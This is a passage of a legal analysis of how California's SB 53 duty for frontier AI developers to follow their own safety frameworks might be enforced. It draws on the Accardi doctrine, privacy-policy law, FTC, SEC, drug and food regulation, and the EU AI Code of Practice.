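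California courts decide case by case how much weight to give an agency's interpretation. In *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), the company disputed a tax on musical instruments it had given away as promotion, and the tax board relied on a published summary of its lawyers' opinion. The California Supreme Court said that judges must consider such an opinion but don't have to follow it. A valid rule that an agency makes under power from the legislature, by contrast, binds courts much as a statute does. Courts give an opinion more weight if the agency has relevant expertise, if senior officials considered the question carefully, and if the agency has been consistent. An agency also has an advantage when it interprets a regulation it wrote itself.

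The attorney general would do poorly on most of these factors. The office didn't write OpenAI's framework and has no special expertise in AI, and its first interpretation might appear in a complaint against the company. General guidance published before any dispute would deserve more respect. Such guidance would also be more useful on a question that affects every framework, such as whether descriptions bind a developer, than on how two columns in OpenAI's table relate.

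The judge therefore makes the final decision and has no strong reason to defer to either side. Judges ordinarily read a document as a whole and prefer a meaning that gives each part some effect. This approach favours the Midas Project's reading, mainly because OpenAI listed lack of autonomy as a way to satisfy the requirement. OpenAI could still offer evidence about how people in the field use its technical terms.

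The drawback of leaving this to judges is delay. The Midas Project notes that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model's release. By September 2026, the Midas Project was making a separate allegation about missing risk tiers, involving models OpenAI had since released.

### Whether an unclear rule can support a penalty

OpenAI could lose the argument about meaning and still avoid a penalty. Constitutional due process bars the government from punishing someone under a rule that didn't give fair notice of what it required. In *General Electric Co. v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its rules on toxic chemicals, but threw out the company's fine because the rules hadn't made that reading clear enough. A California judge could likewise adopt the Midas Project's reading for the future and decline to penalise OpenAI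 for its conduct in February.

The obvious reply is that OpenAI, unlike General Electric, wrote the rules it had to interpret. The fair-notice doctrine spares people from having to guess what the government meant, but OpenAI could ask its own staff what the framework meant. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court tolerated more vagueness in business regulation partly because businesses can plan ahead and may be able to ask officials for clarification. OpenAI could have rewritten the sentence itself, and the Midas Project argued that it should have done so before the release.

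This reply doesn't cover every case. The employees who drafted the table in 2025 might not have foreseen a reading that the attorney general proposes years later, especially an inventive one. But OpenAI can't claim to be surprised by the Midas Project's reading, because it described that reading in the system card on the day of the release. It has a better claim to surprise for the period before then, because the disputed safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment, which may have begun before anyone at OpenAI noticed the problem.

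OpenAI could also invoke the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve a remaining ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. A civil penalty is a punishment too, but section 1654 would favour the reading against OpenAI, so a judge might have to choose between the two rules. Lenity seems the weaker one here. In *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), a case about lead in taps, the California Supreme Court said that courts generally interpret civil statutes broadly when those statutes protect the public. Lenity also exists partly to make legislatures write clearly before the state punishes anyone, but OpenAI wrote the unclear words in this dispute. If the judge thought the two readings were almost equally plausible, that would be a reason for a smaller penalty.

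### Rules made in advance in New York

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services may be able to settle some of these questions before a dispute begins. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office must give notice and take public comments before making regulations. Those regulations may include additional reporting or publication requirements, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

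The office could, for example, require a developer to publish any disputed interpretation before relying on it to release a model. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to announce its reading of the table while outsiders could still object. The office could also try to provide that the published text governs until the developer publishes a change. Rules like these would give developers notice they might not have if the attorney general first announced an interpretation in a lawsuit.

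The office's power to rule on the meaning of one company's table is less clear, because regulations suit general questions. Still, the office will be well placed to notice problems, because every three months large developers must send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law firm O'Melveny notes that California's Office of Emergency Services receives similar reports. Officials in either state might therefore learn of a risky internal deployment before the public does, but only the New York office could respond with a general rule about how developers must explain their frameworks.

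## The Accardi doctrine: government agencies bound by their own rules

Government agencies argued about whether they had to follow their own rules long before AI companies did. Under the Accardi doctrine, an American agency must follow its own binding regulations until it changes them. The doctrine is named after a deportation case in which the Supreme Court held that officials might have broken their own rule even though they were free to decide the case either way.

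That holding is useful for a framework with a clause like "safeguards we judge sufficient". Contract law suggests that a developer must make such a judgment honestly, but it protects the other party to a contract, and a framework has no other party. The holding in Joseph Accardi's case did not depend on a contract, since he had none with the government.

### A board that had to make up its own mind

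Accardi was born in Italy and entered the United States by train from Canada in 1932, without a visa or an inspection. The government began proceedings to deport him in 1947. He admitted that he was deportable but applied for a suspension of deportation. The law provided that the Attorney General "may" grant one to people of good character who met certain conditions, but no statute entitled Accardi to it.

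The Attorney General had delegated this discretion by regulation to the Board of Immigration Appeals. He appointed the Board's members, could remove them at will, and could review and overturn their decisions. In October 1952, while Accardi's appeal was pending, Attorney General James McGranery announced that he planned to deport certain "unsavory characters". The Board rejected the appeal the following April. Accardi alleged that McGranery had circulated a confidential list of 100 people he wanted deported, including Accardi, and that the Board could no longer consider his case fairly.

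In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Accardi by five votes to four. Justice Clark stressed that the Court objected to the Board of Immigration Appeals' alleged failure to exercise its own discretion at all, and was not reviewing "the manner in which discretion was exercised". Accardi would get a new hearing if he could prove that Attorney General McGranery had dictated the result, but the Board could lawfully refuse him again.

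Justice Jackson, dissenting, compared a suspension to a pardon. He wrote that the Board's members were the Attorney General's own staff, so their decision was legally his, however much he had influenced them. The objection is sensible because McGranery could have let the Board decide and then overruled it. Clark answered that the regulation required the Board to use its own judgment, and that the Attorney General could not bypass the Board while the regulation remained in force.

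The same reasoning would apply to a framework under which a safety committee "reaches its own recommendation" on each model before the chief executive decides. The chief executive can reject the recommendation after reading it and still follow the framework, but violates it by telling the committee in advance what to recommend, even if the company releases the same model on the same day. The company chose to promise readers a separate opinion from the committee, which answers any argument like Jackson's that the members are only its employees.

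Accardi gained little from his victory. The Board would rehear his case only if he first proved his allegation in a trial court. Board members testified there that nobody had influenced them, and the judge believed them. In *Shaughnessy v. Accardi* (1955), the Supreme Court accepted that there had been no list, and that three of the five members had not known Accardi was in McGranery's deportation programme. An appeals court had thought the publicity influenced the Board unconsciously, but Clark dismissed this as speculation. Justice Black objected in dissent that the finding rested almost entirely on the members' own denials, even though the Attorney General could dismiss them at will. Members of a safety committee accused of taking orders would probably deny it too, and they also depend on an employer for their jobs.

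### Rules nobody had to write

In 1945, John Service, an American diplomat, gave copies of some of his reports to the editor of the magazine *Amerasia*. A grand jury refused to indict him, and the State Department repeatedly cleared him of disloyalty. In December 1951, a board outside the department found reasonable doubt about his loyalty, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson dismissed him because of that finding.

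Congress had given Acheson "absolute discretion" to dismiss diplomats. But the department's regulations allowed the Secretary to dismiss someone on loyalty grounds only if the department's own officials had first found against that person, and they had found in Service's favour. In *Service v. Dulles* (1957), Justice Harlan held the dismissal invalid. Acheson had not been obliged to restrict his own power, but once he had done so he could not ignore the restriction "so long as the Regulations remained unchanged".

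The department had revised its regulations before the dismissal, and the government argued that the newer version applied. That version required a decision on all the evidence, after consideration of the complete file. Acheson had relied solely on the outside board's finding and made no independent determination. This violated both versions, so Harlan did not need to choose between them.

A developer is in Acheson's position when it promises more than SB 53 requires. The Act does not require outside testing, but a developer that promises it for every model in its framework cannot excuse skipping a test by pointing out that the promise was optional.

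The Interior Department made a similar mistake with Vitarelli, an education specialist. It could have fired him without giving a reason, but it fired him as a security risk. In *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959), Harlan held that the department then had to follow its procedure for security cases, which it had broken in at least three ways. The written charges named three of Vitarelli's associates, but officials questioned him about many other people and organisations, including Consumers Union. They let the hearing go so far beyond the charges that someone asked whether he was a religious man. They also used information from an informant whom they named but did not call for cross-examination.

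While Vitarelli's lawsuit was pending, the department produced a second dismissal notice that omitted the security grounds. The department filed the notice in October 1956 but dated it September 1954. Five justices refused to treat it as a new dismissal, because its only purpose was to defeat the lawsuit. The other four would have let it end Vitarelli's employment from 1956, but they did not think it could make the 1954 dismissal valid. Justice Frankfurter, who wrote for those four, agreed that courts should hold an agency strictly to the standards it claims to follow.

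A developer that released a model in breach of its framework might try something similar by rewriting its records to show that it had used a different procedure. *Vitarelli* suggests that a court should judge the release by the procedure the developer claimed to be following at the time.

### Rules an agency may relax

An agency's decision can still be lawful when the agency has departed from one of its own rules. American Farm Lines, a trucking business, asked the Interstate Commerce Commission for temporary permission to carry freight. The Commission's rules required supporting statements from customers, each containing 11 items of information, including whether the customer had tried existing carriers. The Commission granted permission although the statements did not strictly meet these requirements, and rival carriers sued.

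The Supreme Court sided with the Interstate Commerce Commission in *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970). The rules existed mainly to give the Commission information, and the Court called them "mere aids" to the Commission's discretion. An agency may relax a rule of that kind unless the person complaining can show substantial prejudice, meaning real harm to that person's ability to argue the case. The rival carriers had still been able to make their objections.

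The Court distinguished two kinds of earlier case. In *Vitarelli*, the rules gave important protections to an individual who otherwise had almost none. In *Accardi*, officials allegedly failed to exercise the independent discretion that a rule required. An agency may therefore overlook a gap in the paperwork for a decision but may not skip a judgment that its own rule requires.

Courts have had more trouble applying the doctrine to internal manuals. Legislative rules are regulations that federal agencies make under power from Congress, usually after inviting public comment, and they bind the public much as statutes do. A manual contains instructions only for the agency's staff.

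*Morton v. Ruiz* (1974) concerned a man whom the Bureau of Indian Affairs had refused benefits because he lived outside a reservation. The Bureau's manual required it to publish its eligibility requirements, but it had never published this one. The Supreme Court ruled against the Bureau and wrote that agencies must follow their own procedures when "the rights of individuals are affected". Metzger and Stack (2017), in *Internal Administrative Law*, explain that the decision can be read as making an agency's manual enforceable. But the Court also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute governing federal agencies' procedures, which separately required the Bureau to publish such a policy.

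But five years later, in *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the Court let prosecutors use evidence that an agency had gathered in violation of its own rules. Tax officials had recorded conversations with a taxpayer without the Justice Department approval that their manual required. The Court reasoned that the public is better off if agencies write strict manuals and sometimes break them than if they write no rules, or only advisory ones, for fear of losing evidence.

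Lower courts still disagree about whether agencies must follow their own manuals. *Manual Override* (Gray 2014) describes a split over the manual that the Social Security Administration uses for disability appeals. The federal appeals courts for the Third and Ninth Circuits treat it as unenforceable, but Metzger and Stack cite a Fifth Circuit decision from 2000 that required the agency to comply with a manual that lacked the force of law.

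Metzger and Stack share the worry behind *Caceres*, arguing that when judges enforce internal rules, agencies have a reason to write vaguer ones, and staff then develop unpublished understandings of what those rules require. Since the early 1990s, agencies have also attached standard disclaimers to their guidance, saying it binds nobody. Metzger and Stack concede that the effect on agencies' behaviour is hard to trace. Some judges have ignored the disclaimers when a document was binding in practice.

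The same could happen at an AI company, which might promise "appropriate" testing in its public framework and specify the tests in an internal checklist. But the California legislature weighed this drawback, or at least accepted it, when it made frameworks enforceable. A judge could not cite *Caceres* to undo that choice, and a disclaimer would not release a developer from a statutory duty.

### Why the rules bind an agency

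The Supreme Court has never settled why agencies must follow their own regulations. In *Accardi*, Justice Clark referred to "that due process required by the regulations", which suggests that the duty comes from the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. In *Vitarelli*, Justice Frankfurter called the doctrine "judicially evolved". In *Caceres*, the Court suggested that the Administrative Procedure Act might be relevant, since it lets courts set aside agency action that is "not in accordance with law".

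Merrill (2006), in *The Accardi Principle*, found hints of three theories in the Court's opinions and proposed a clearer basis for the doctrine. Merrill argues that legislative rules bind the agency because they have the force of law. Congress gives agencies the power to make these rules, and in the American legal system a law binds the officials who made it as well as everyone else. Merrill concedes that no written source states this principle and calls it constitutional only "in the small 'c' sense".

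The source of the doctrine matters when an agency breaks a rule that gives nobody a personal right. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023) examines regulatory deadlines that agencies set for themselves. In one regulation, the Environmental Protection Agency wrote that it "shall" propose any controls on toxic vehicle emissions by 1 July 2003. It missed the date and argued that the deadline must be discretionary because it had been free not to set one. A federal judge rejected that argument in *Sierra Club v. Leavitt* (2005), citing *Service*.

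Due process explains this result badly, because the agency had not denied anyone a fair hearing. Mastrodimos prefers to explain it by the separation of powers. An agency that both writes and applies a rule has a conflict of interest, and courts need to stop it from exempting itself from it.

Judges do not enforce every deadline an agency sets for itself. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had a policy of finishing certain rules within 120 days of a hearing, but it missed that deadline after hearings on smoking at work. The agency called the deadline "aspirational only", and in 1996 a federal appeals court agreed that the agency had meant to set goals, partly because the court had already treated the agency's statutory deadlines as flexible. The ruling is a reason not to treat every date in a safety framework as a firm commitment, though a developer that means a date as a target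 would be wise to write "we aim to".

In disputes about personal liberty, courts still connect the doctrine with due process. In *Ceesay v. Kurzdorfer* (2025), a federal judge in New York ordered the release of a man whom immigration officials had detained again without following their own regulations on revoking release.

### From agencies to AI developers

The *Accardi* doctrine is a federal doctrine about government, so no California court has to apply it to a company. An attorney general could still argue by analogy that "comply" in SB 53 should require what *Accardi* required, which is that the people a rule assigns to make a judgment actually make it. Developers, like agencies, have to follow certain rules that they wrote, and courts have already worked out what it means to follow a rule that calls for a judgment.

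Without SB 53, the analogy would fail because OpenAI has no delegated power to make rules for the public, and on Merrill's theory that power is why an agency's regulations bind it. *Wilkinson v. Legal Services Corp.* (1998) comes closest to extending the doctrine to a private body. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia presumed that courts can review an *Accardi* claim against a "private" corporation that the government created, if Congress has given it power to make regulations with the force of law. Being a corporation therefore does not in itself rule out an *Accardi* claim, but a developer that writes a framework governs only its own conduct.

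The separation of powers also provides little support for extending the Accardi doctrine to AI developers, because a company that ignores its own safety policy has not placed the government above the law. The company does have the conflict of interest that concerned Mastrodimos, since it writes the rule, applies it, and profits from applying it leniently. That conflict is a good reason for a legislature to impose a duty, but it is not enough for a judge to create one.

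Federal judges had to infer that agencies must follow their own regulations, and they still disagree about why. In SB 53, the California legislature expressly required large frontier developers to "comply with" their own frameworks. The attorney general would need the *Accardi* cases only to help explain what those words require.

The developer's strongest objection is that these cases protected individuals from the government. Accardi faced deportation, and Service and Vitarelli had lost their jobs after accusations of disloyalty. Harlan wanted "scrupulous observance" of the rules in Vitarelli's case because a security hearing lacked many of the protections of a trial. In an SB 53 case, the government would be using the developer's rules to punish the developer. It would be odd if a doctrine that restrains officials made it easier for them to impose a penalty.

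This objection is a good reason not to demand strict compliance with every detail of a framework. It is a weaker reason to excuse decision-makers from exercising real judgment. Clark relied on what the regulation required the Board to do, and the Board would have failed to do it whether or not anyone sympathised with Accardi. If a developer promises in its framework that a committee will exercise judgment, the framework likewise requires the committee to do so.

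The distinction between legislative rules and manuals applies here only in modified form. A framework binds the developer even though it has never been through public comment and might look like guidance to an administrative lawyer. A similar distinction does exist between the framework and the checklists and handbooks that staff use to carry it out. An engineer who skips an item on an internal checklist has not necessarily caused a breach of the framework, but the omission is a breach if the framework promises that staff will complete the checklist.

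The rule that an agency may relax procedures that exist for its own convenience should not extend to AI safety frameworks. Frameworks rarely give any individual a procedural right, so a developer could claim that almost everything in its framework exists for its own convenience. The attorney general sues on behalf of the public, which has an interest in these procedures even when they give nobody a right to a hearing.

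A court can still use a procedure's purpose to interpret it. Suppose a framework says the safety committee will receive test results on a standard form five days before it votes. If the committee gets complete results by email four and a half days before the vote and studies them carefully, a court could reasonably find that the developer complied, because the form and deadline exist to make an informed vote possible. The developer cannot rely on that reading if the results arrive after the vote.

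The attorney general should not have to prove prejudice either. A carrier that wants a court to overturn a rival's permit has to show that the error prejudiced it, but SB 53 penalises the failure to comply itself. A developer that skipped a promised test would therefore be in breach even if the model would have passed, though the lack of harm would be a reason for a smaller penalty.

Harlan's limit in *Service*, that a rule binds only while it remains unchanged, fits SB 53 well. A developer can amend its framework without asking anyone, as long as it publishes material changes, while an agency that made a rule after public comment must usually invite comments again before changing it. Since a developer can replace an unworkable procedure before its next release, it has little excuse for ignoring one that is still in its published framework.

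## Other laws that make companies follow rules they wrote

Companies had legal duties to follow their own written rules long before SB 53. A drug manufacturer must follow the production procedures it wrote, and a website operator in California must follow its posted privacy policy. These laws are closer to SB 53 than the *Accardi* cases are, because they bind private businesses instead of the government. Several also address whether a company can be liable for an innocent failure to follow its own rules, a question the California legislature left open in 2025.

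### Management-based regulation

A government that wants safer meat could make every plant install a particular machine, limit the bacteria allowed in the finished product, or make each plant work out how its meat might become contaminated and write a plan to prevent that. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) use the term "management-based regulation" for the third kind of law, which requires companies to plan but lets them choose the measures.

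They argued that the approach works best when the government can't easily measure results, and when companies differ too much or change too quickly for one prescribed method to suit them all. Frontier AI fits this description well. Nobody can measure a model's contribution to a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a safety test that legislators chose in 2025 might already be useless.

The difficulty is that a company's interests differ from the public's. Coglianese and Lazer modelled this as two decisions. A company first decides whether to plan, knowing what planning costs and what penalty to expect if it doesn't. Once it has a plan, it learns what it would gain or lose by carrying the plan out. It will do so only if it would gain, or if its loss would be smaller than the penalty it expects for ignoring the plan, given the chance of getting caught.

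In their example, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 on average, so the company will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a hazard that the regulator would make the company spend $2 million to fix. The average value of planning falls to minus $100,000, so the company would rather not plan.

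A duty to follow one's own plan can therefore discourage planning. SB 53 partly avoids this by making the framework compulsory, but a developer can still search less thoroughly for dangers or write a framework that costs little to follow. Coglianese and Lazer predicted that companies would write such plans if the regulator couldn't evaluate the planning itself.

A Massachusetts law requires companies to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals, but doesn't require them to carry the plans out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, which shows that a duty to follow the plan isn't always necessary. The law relies on companies finding changes that save them money. A safeguard that delays a profitable AI model is much less likely to save its developer money, so a duty to comply is more necessary in SB 53.

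Regulators can also review plans before companies start using them, as Canada did for fish processors. Coglianese and Lazer thought early review was most useful when the criteria for a good plan were unclear, or when companies might treat planning as mere paperwork. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. Cost, the usual objection to early review, is a weak objection in California because only a handful of companies are large frontier developers. By comparison, the two main federal rules on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 and 15,000 facilities.

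A better objection is that regulators lack expertise. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant it oversaw, but a 2002 federal audit found that they could check only whether a plant was following its safety plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought reviewing every plan could take them five more years. California's attorney general is in a similar position for a different reason, because SB 53 sets no safety level to judge a framework against.

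Coglianese and Nash's *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations* describes management-based regulation as making companies regulate themselves while the government keeps the power to check whether their management is adequate. SB 53 only partly fits that description. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would at least have required annual outside audits of compliance from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

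### California's privacy-policy law

The closest match to SB 53's duty to comply is California's Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003, which is in the same division of the Business and Professions Code. It requires commercial websites that collect personal information about Californians to post a privacy policy. The policy must cover certain topics, such as what the site collects and who might receive it, but the Act doesn't limit what the site may do with the information. "Any policy will do" as long as the operator follows it, according to a legislative analysis quoted in the California Court of Appeal's *People ex rel. Kamala Harris v. Delta Air Lines, Inc* (2016).

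No official reviews an operator's posted policy, but under *Business and Professions Code section 22576*, as reproduced by Public.Law, the operator breaks the law if it fails to comply with that policy either "knowingly and willfully" or "negligently and materially".

Suppose an online shop promises to delete customers' addresses after 30 days. If the owner deliberately keeps one address for 31 days, the shop has violated section 22576, however trivial the breach. If the owner carelessly lets a broken program keep thousands of addresses for a year, the breach is probably both negligent and material, which would also be a violation. But a careless one-day delay in deleting one address doesn't violate the section, and neither does a failure that a careful owner could not have prevented, even if the consequences are serious.

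Attorney General Kamala Harris tried to enforce this law against Delta Air Lines in 2012. The state alleged that the Fly Delta app, which collected information such as customers' photographs and location, had no privacy policy of its own and did not comply with the one on Delta's website. It also alleged that both failures were either deliberate or both negligent and material. Because the 2003 Act has no enforcement provision, Harris sued under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and sought $2,500 per violation. The courts held that federal airline law preempted the suit, so Delta paid nothing and the California Court of Appeal did not have to decide what counts as a negligent and material breach.

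More recent cases have relied less on the duty to follow a posted policy. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Settlement with DoorDash* (2024) describes a $375,000 settlement that included a claim under the 2003 Act. But that claim alleged that DoorDash's policy failed to disclose that it gave customers' information to a marketing cooperative, not that DoorDash broke the policy.

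General Motors (GM) broke its own privacy policy, according to the California Attorney General's *Consumers Must Be in the Driver's Seat* (2026). The policy said GM did not sell driving or location data, but from 2020 to 2024 the company allegedly sold such data about hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers. GM agreed to pay $12.75 million without admitting liability. The Attorney General obtained the resulting judgment under the California Consumer Privacy Act and the Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The suit also relied on false-advertising law, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's *General Motors to Pay $12.75M to Settle California Consumer Protection Lawsuit* (2026).

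The Consumer Privacy Act limits how companies may use personal data regardless of what their policies promise, so the state could challenge GM's conduct directly. The state would have fewer alternatives against an AI developer that released a dangerous model, because SB 53 contains no general ban on releasing one. This makes the duty of developers to comply with their own frameworks more important to the attorney general than section 22576 has been.

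### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a broken privacy promise as deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Section 5 doesn't require a company to write a privacy policy or expressly require it to follow one. The FTC has to show that the company said something likely to mislead reasonable consumers about a matter important to them, but not that it meant to deceive anyone. The FTC doesn't review privacy policies before companies publish them.

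On 30 March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. OkCupid had told users that it shared their personal information only as its policy described, or after telling them and letting them opt out. The FTC alleged that OkCupid nevertheless gave an unrelated company access to the photos, locations and demographic details of millions of users, according to Hudson Cook's *FTC Announces Enforcement Resolution with Online Dating Service Providers*. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) identifies the recipient as an AI company.

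The settlement permanently bans both companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal information. It required no payment and no deletion of data, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. Venable adds that, unlike many earlier privacy orders, the settlement did not require a continuing compliance programme.

The companies could face financial penalties if they break the order, according to the National Law Review. Facebook, for example, paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated an earlier FTC privacy order. But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception under Section 5 alone.

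SB 53 is stricter in this respect, because the attorney general can seek a penalty for a developer's first breach and doesn't have to prove that the breach misled anyone.

### Investment advisers

Securities regulators also set a standard for the company's rules themselves. Rule 206(4)-7 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars a registered investment adviser from advising clients unless it adopts and implements written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent violations of the federal law on advisers. The adviser must also appoint a chief compliance officer and review the policies every year.

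The SEC doesn't approve investment advisers' compliance policies in advance, but its examiners can ask to see them during an inspection. The SEC can then object that the policies were poorly designed or that the adviser failed to carry them out. Negligence is enough, so the SEC doesn't have to prove intent.

In 2020 the SEC raised both objections against Ares Management, an investment firm. Ares had invested in a public company and placed an Ares employee on the company's board. The employee could learn things that ordinary investors didn't know, such as planned changes in senior management. Ares later bought more than a million of the company's shares.

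The SEC found that Ares's policies didn't properly address the risks of having an employee on the board. It also found that compliance staff had approved the share purchases without adequately checking and recording whether the employee or his colleagues had inside information. Ares paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings.

An AI developer's safety committee could make the same mistake as Ares's compliance staff by approving a model without asking the questions its framework requires. California's attorney general could seek a penalty for that. But if the framework didn't require any questions, the attorney general would have nothing like the "reasonably designed" standard to rely on.

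### Medicines and food

Drug manufacturers have the most literal duty to follow their own rules. Under section 211.100 of the federal drug regulations, a manufacturer must have written production procedures, and its employees must follow them and document each step as they perform it. Any deviation must be "recorded and justified".

A drug manufacturer's own quality control unit approves its production procedures. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories and reviews manufacturing methods when it decides whether to approve a new drug. If a manufacturer violates the production rules, the law treats the drug as adulterated even if nothing is wrong with the particular bottle. To convict someone of selling it, prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone was negligent or meant to break the law.

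In 2009, a customer complained of black specks in a bottle of Infants' Tylenol made by McNeil, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. McNeil later found that the specks included nickel and chromium, but it did not carry out a plan to correct the problem and prevent it from happening again. In 2015, the company pleaded guilty to selling adulterated medicines and agreed to pay a $20 million fine and forfeit another $5 million.

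The requirement to record and justify deviations would be useful in an AI safety framework. A new model might make a promised test meaningless, and the developer would then have good reason to replace the test at short notice. SB 53 has no general procedure for such cases, so the developer would have to write its own.

Food companies write plans under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A meat plant identifies the stages at which contamination could occur and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It also decides how staff will check the limits and what they will do if one isn't met. The Department of Agriculture doesn't approve the plan beforehand, but its regulations let it find the plant's system inadequate because the plan is deficient or because employees "are not performing tasks specified" in it. The department doesn't have to show that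 anyone was at fault, and it can suspend inspection, which stops the plant from selling its meat.

The department also set limits on some bacteria, though it couldn't always enforce them. Coglianese and Lazer describe a 2001 case in which a federal appeals court rejected the department's salmonella standard, partly because it measured contamination that might have been in the meat before it reached the plant. A plant must have a plan even without such a standard, but the regulator then has less evidence of whether the plan works.

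In 2020, the restaurant chain Chipotle agreed to pay $25 million to resolve criminal charges over outbreaks of foodborne illness that had sickened more than 1,100 people. Prosecutors attributed some of the outbreaks to employees who broke company rules, including one meant to keep sick staff away from work. But they charged Chipotle with adulterating food, and the broken rules mainly helped explain how that had happened. Under SB 53, a developer would violate the law by breaking its own rule, whether or not anyone was harmed.

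### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. A provider can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that it complies. Like SB 53, the Code requires signatories to write and carry out a safety framework, but it also sets a standard the framework must meet.

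METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for developers that marks which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53. It quotes the Code's requirement that a framework be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. METR warns that it does not believe the sample is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

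A developer could nevertheless adopt that sample in California. If it filled in the blanks, covered all ten required topics and followed what it had written, the attorney general would have few grounds to object. In Europe, the Commission could object that the framework was inadequate even if the developer had followed it exactly.

The Code also requires signatories to assess at least once a year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. They must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, but they don't need the Office's approval before using it. The AI Office can ask for further documents and evaluate a model itself.

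The Commission's power to fine these providers began on 2 August 2026, so there is no decided case to compare with the American ones. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider infringed the AI Act "intentionally or negligently", and departing from the Code is only evidence of an infringement.

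The difference matters for OpenAI, which wrote the FGF for both California and Europe. In California, the main question about a release is whether OpenAI judged the remaining risk the way it said it would. The European Commission can also question whether OpenAI's idea of acceptable risk is strict enough.

### A breach without fault

Unlike section 22576, SB 53 does not require a developer's failure to comply with its framework to be knowing, negligent or material. Courts often infer that a legislature left out a requirement on purpose if it included that requirement in a similar law. On that reasoning, the attorney general wouldn't have to prove fault, and even a minor departure from the framework could be a violation.

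The comparison isn't conclusive, because the legislature passed the two laws 22 years apart and the drafters of SB 53 may never have thought about section 22576. The rest of SB 53 is stronger evidence. The legislature used "materially" in the false-statement rule and "material" in the rule on publishing changes to a framework, so it could easily have limited the duty to comply in the same way. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in September 2025 the legislature also added the good-faith exception to the false-statement rule and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, but it did not add a fault requirement to the duty to comply.

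Treating AI developers more strictly than website operators is sensible for several reasons. The privacy law covers small businesses whose owners may have copied a policy they barely understood. SB 53's duty covers only very large companies, which can afford lawyers and engineers to check that they are following their frameworks. The possible harm from AI is also much greater. On the other hand, AI developers are writing rules for technology that may surprise them, whereas website operators usually know what their software does with an address.

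Suppose a framework requires a biological-weapons test on the final version of every model. A supplier's software mislabels two files, so the developer tests the second-to-last version despite taking every reasonable precaution. If SB 53 used the privacy law's wording, the developer would not be liable, because it did not act deliberately or negligently. Under the actual wording, the developer failed to comply unless a court reads a defence into the Act. Its lack of fault would then matter mainly to the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

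A developer can reduce this risk by writing the missing fault standard into its framework. For example, if it promises to "take reasonable steps" to test the final version, an unavoidable mistake wouldn't break the promise. But readers would no longer be assured that the test took place. The privacy law makes it safer for a company to make a precise promise, because an innocent failure to keep it isn't a violation.

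SB 53 therefore combines two features that mostly appear separately in these other laws. Like the privacy law, it leaves the quality of the rules to the company, and like drug law, it does not expressly excuse a company that breaks them innocently. A drug manufacturer can't respond to strict liability by writing very weak procedures, because the FDA can reject them, but an AI developer has more room to do so.

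| Regime | Who writes the rules | Minimum standard | Prior review | Inspection | Fault | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developer | Ten topics, but no safety level | None | No routine inspection | None stated in the duty to comply | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California privacy-policy law | Website operator | Required disclosures, but no limits on data use | None | No routine inspection | Knowing and wilful, or negligent and material | Up to $2,500 per violation under the UCL |
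| FTC deception cases | Company | No required content, but statements must not mislead | None | None unless an order requires it | No intent needed | Order, with penalties for breaking it |
| SEC adviser rule | Adviser | Policies reasonably designed to prevent violations | None by the SEC | SEC examinations | Negligence is enough | Civil penalties and censure |
| Drug-manufacturing rules | Manufacturer | Federal manufacturing standards | Company's quality unit, and the FDA for new drugs | FDA inspections | None for the basic offence | Seizure, court orders and criminal fines |
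| Meat-safety rules | Plant | Required hazard plan and limits on some bacteria | None | Inspectors at the plant | None for finding a system inadequate | Suspension of inspection |
| EU Code and AI Act | Provider | State-of-the-art framework | AI Office receives a copy but does not approve it | Document requests and model evaluations | Intent or negligence for fines | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

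## Internal policies in corporate, employment, securities and negligence law

Companies also write many rules that no regulator requires, such as codes of conduct and staff handbooks. The legal effect of breaking one depends on who sues. Suppose an AI company has a voluntary policy, outside any SB 53 framework, that an independent laboratory will test every new model, and it releases one without that test. A shareholder, an employee, an investor and an injured bystander could each cite the policy in court, but they would have to prove different things, and most would have to prove more than that the company broke its policy.

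Under SB 53, a policy binds the company if it is in the company's framework. Older cases on internal policies still help decide what counts as a rule, how a company can change one, and which statements are too vague to violate.

### Board policies and bylaws

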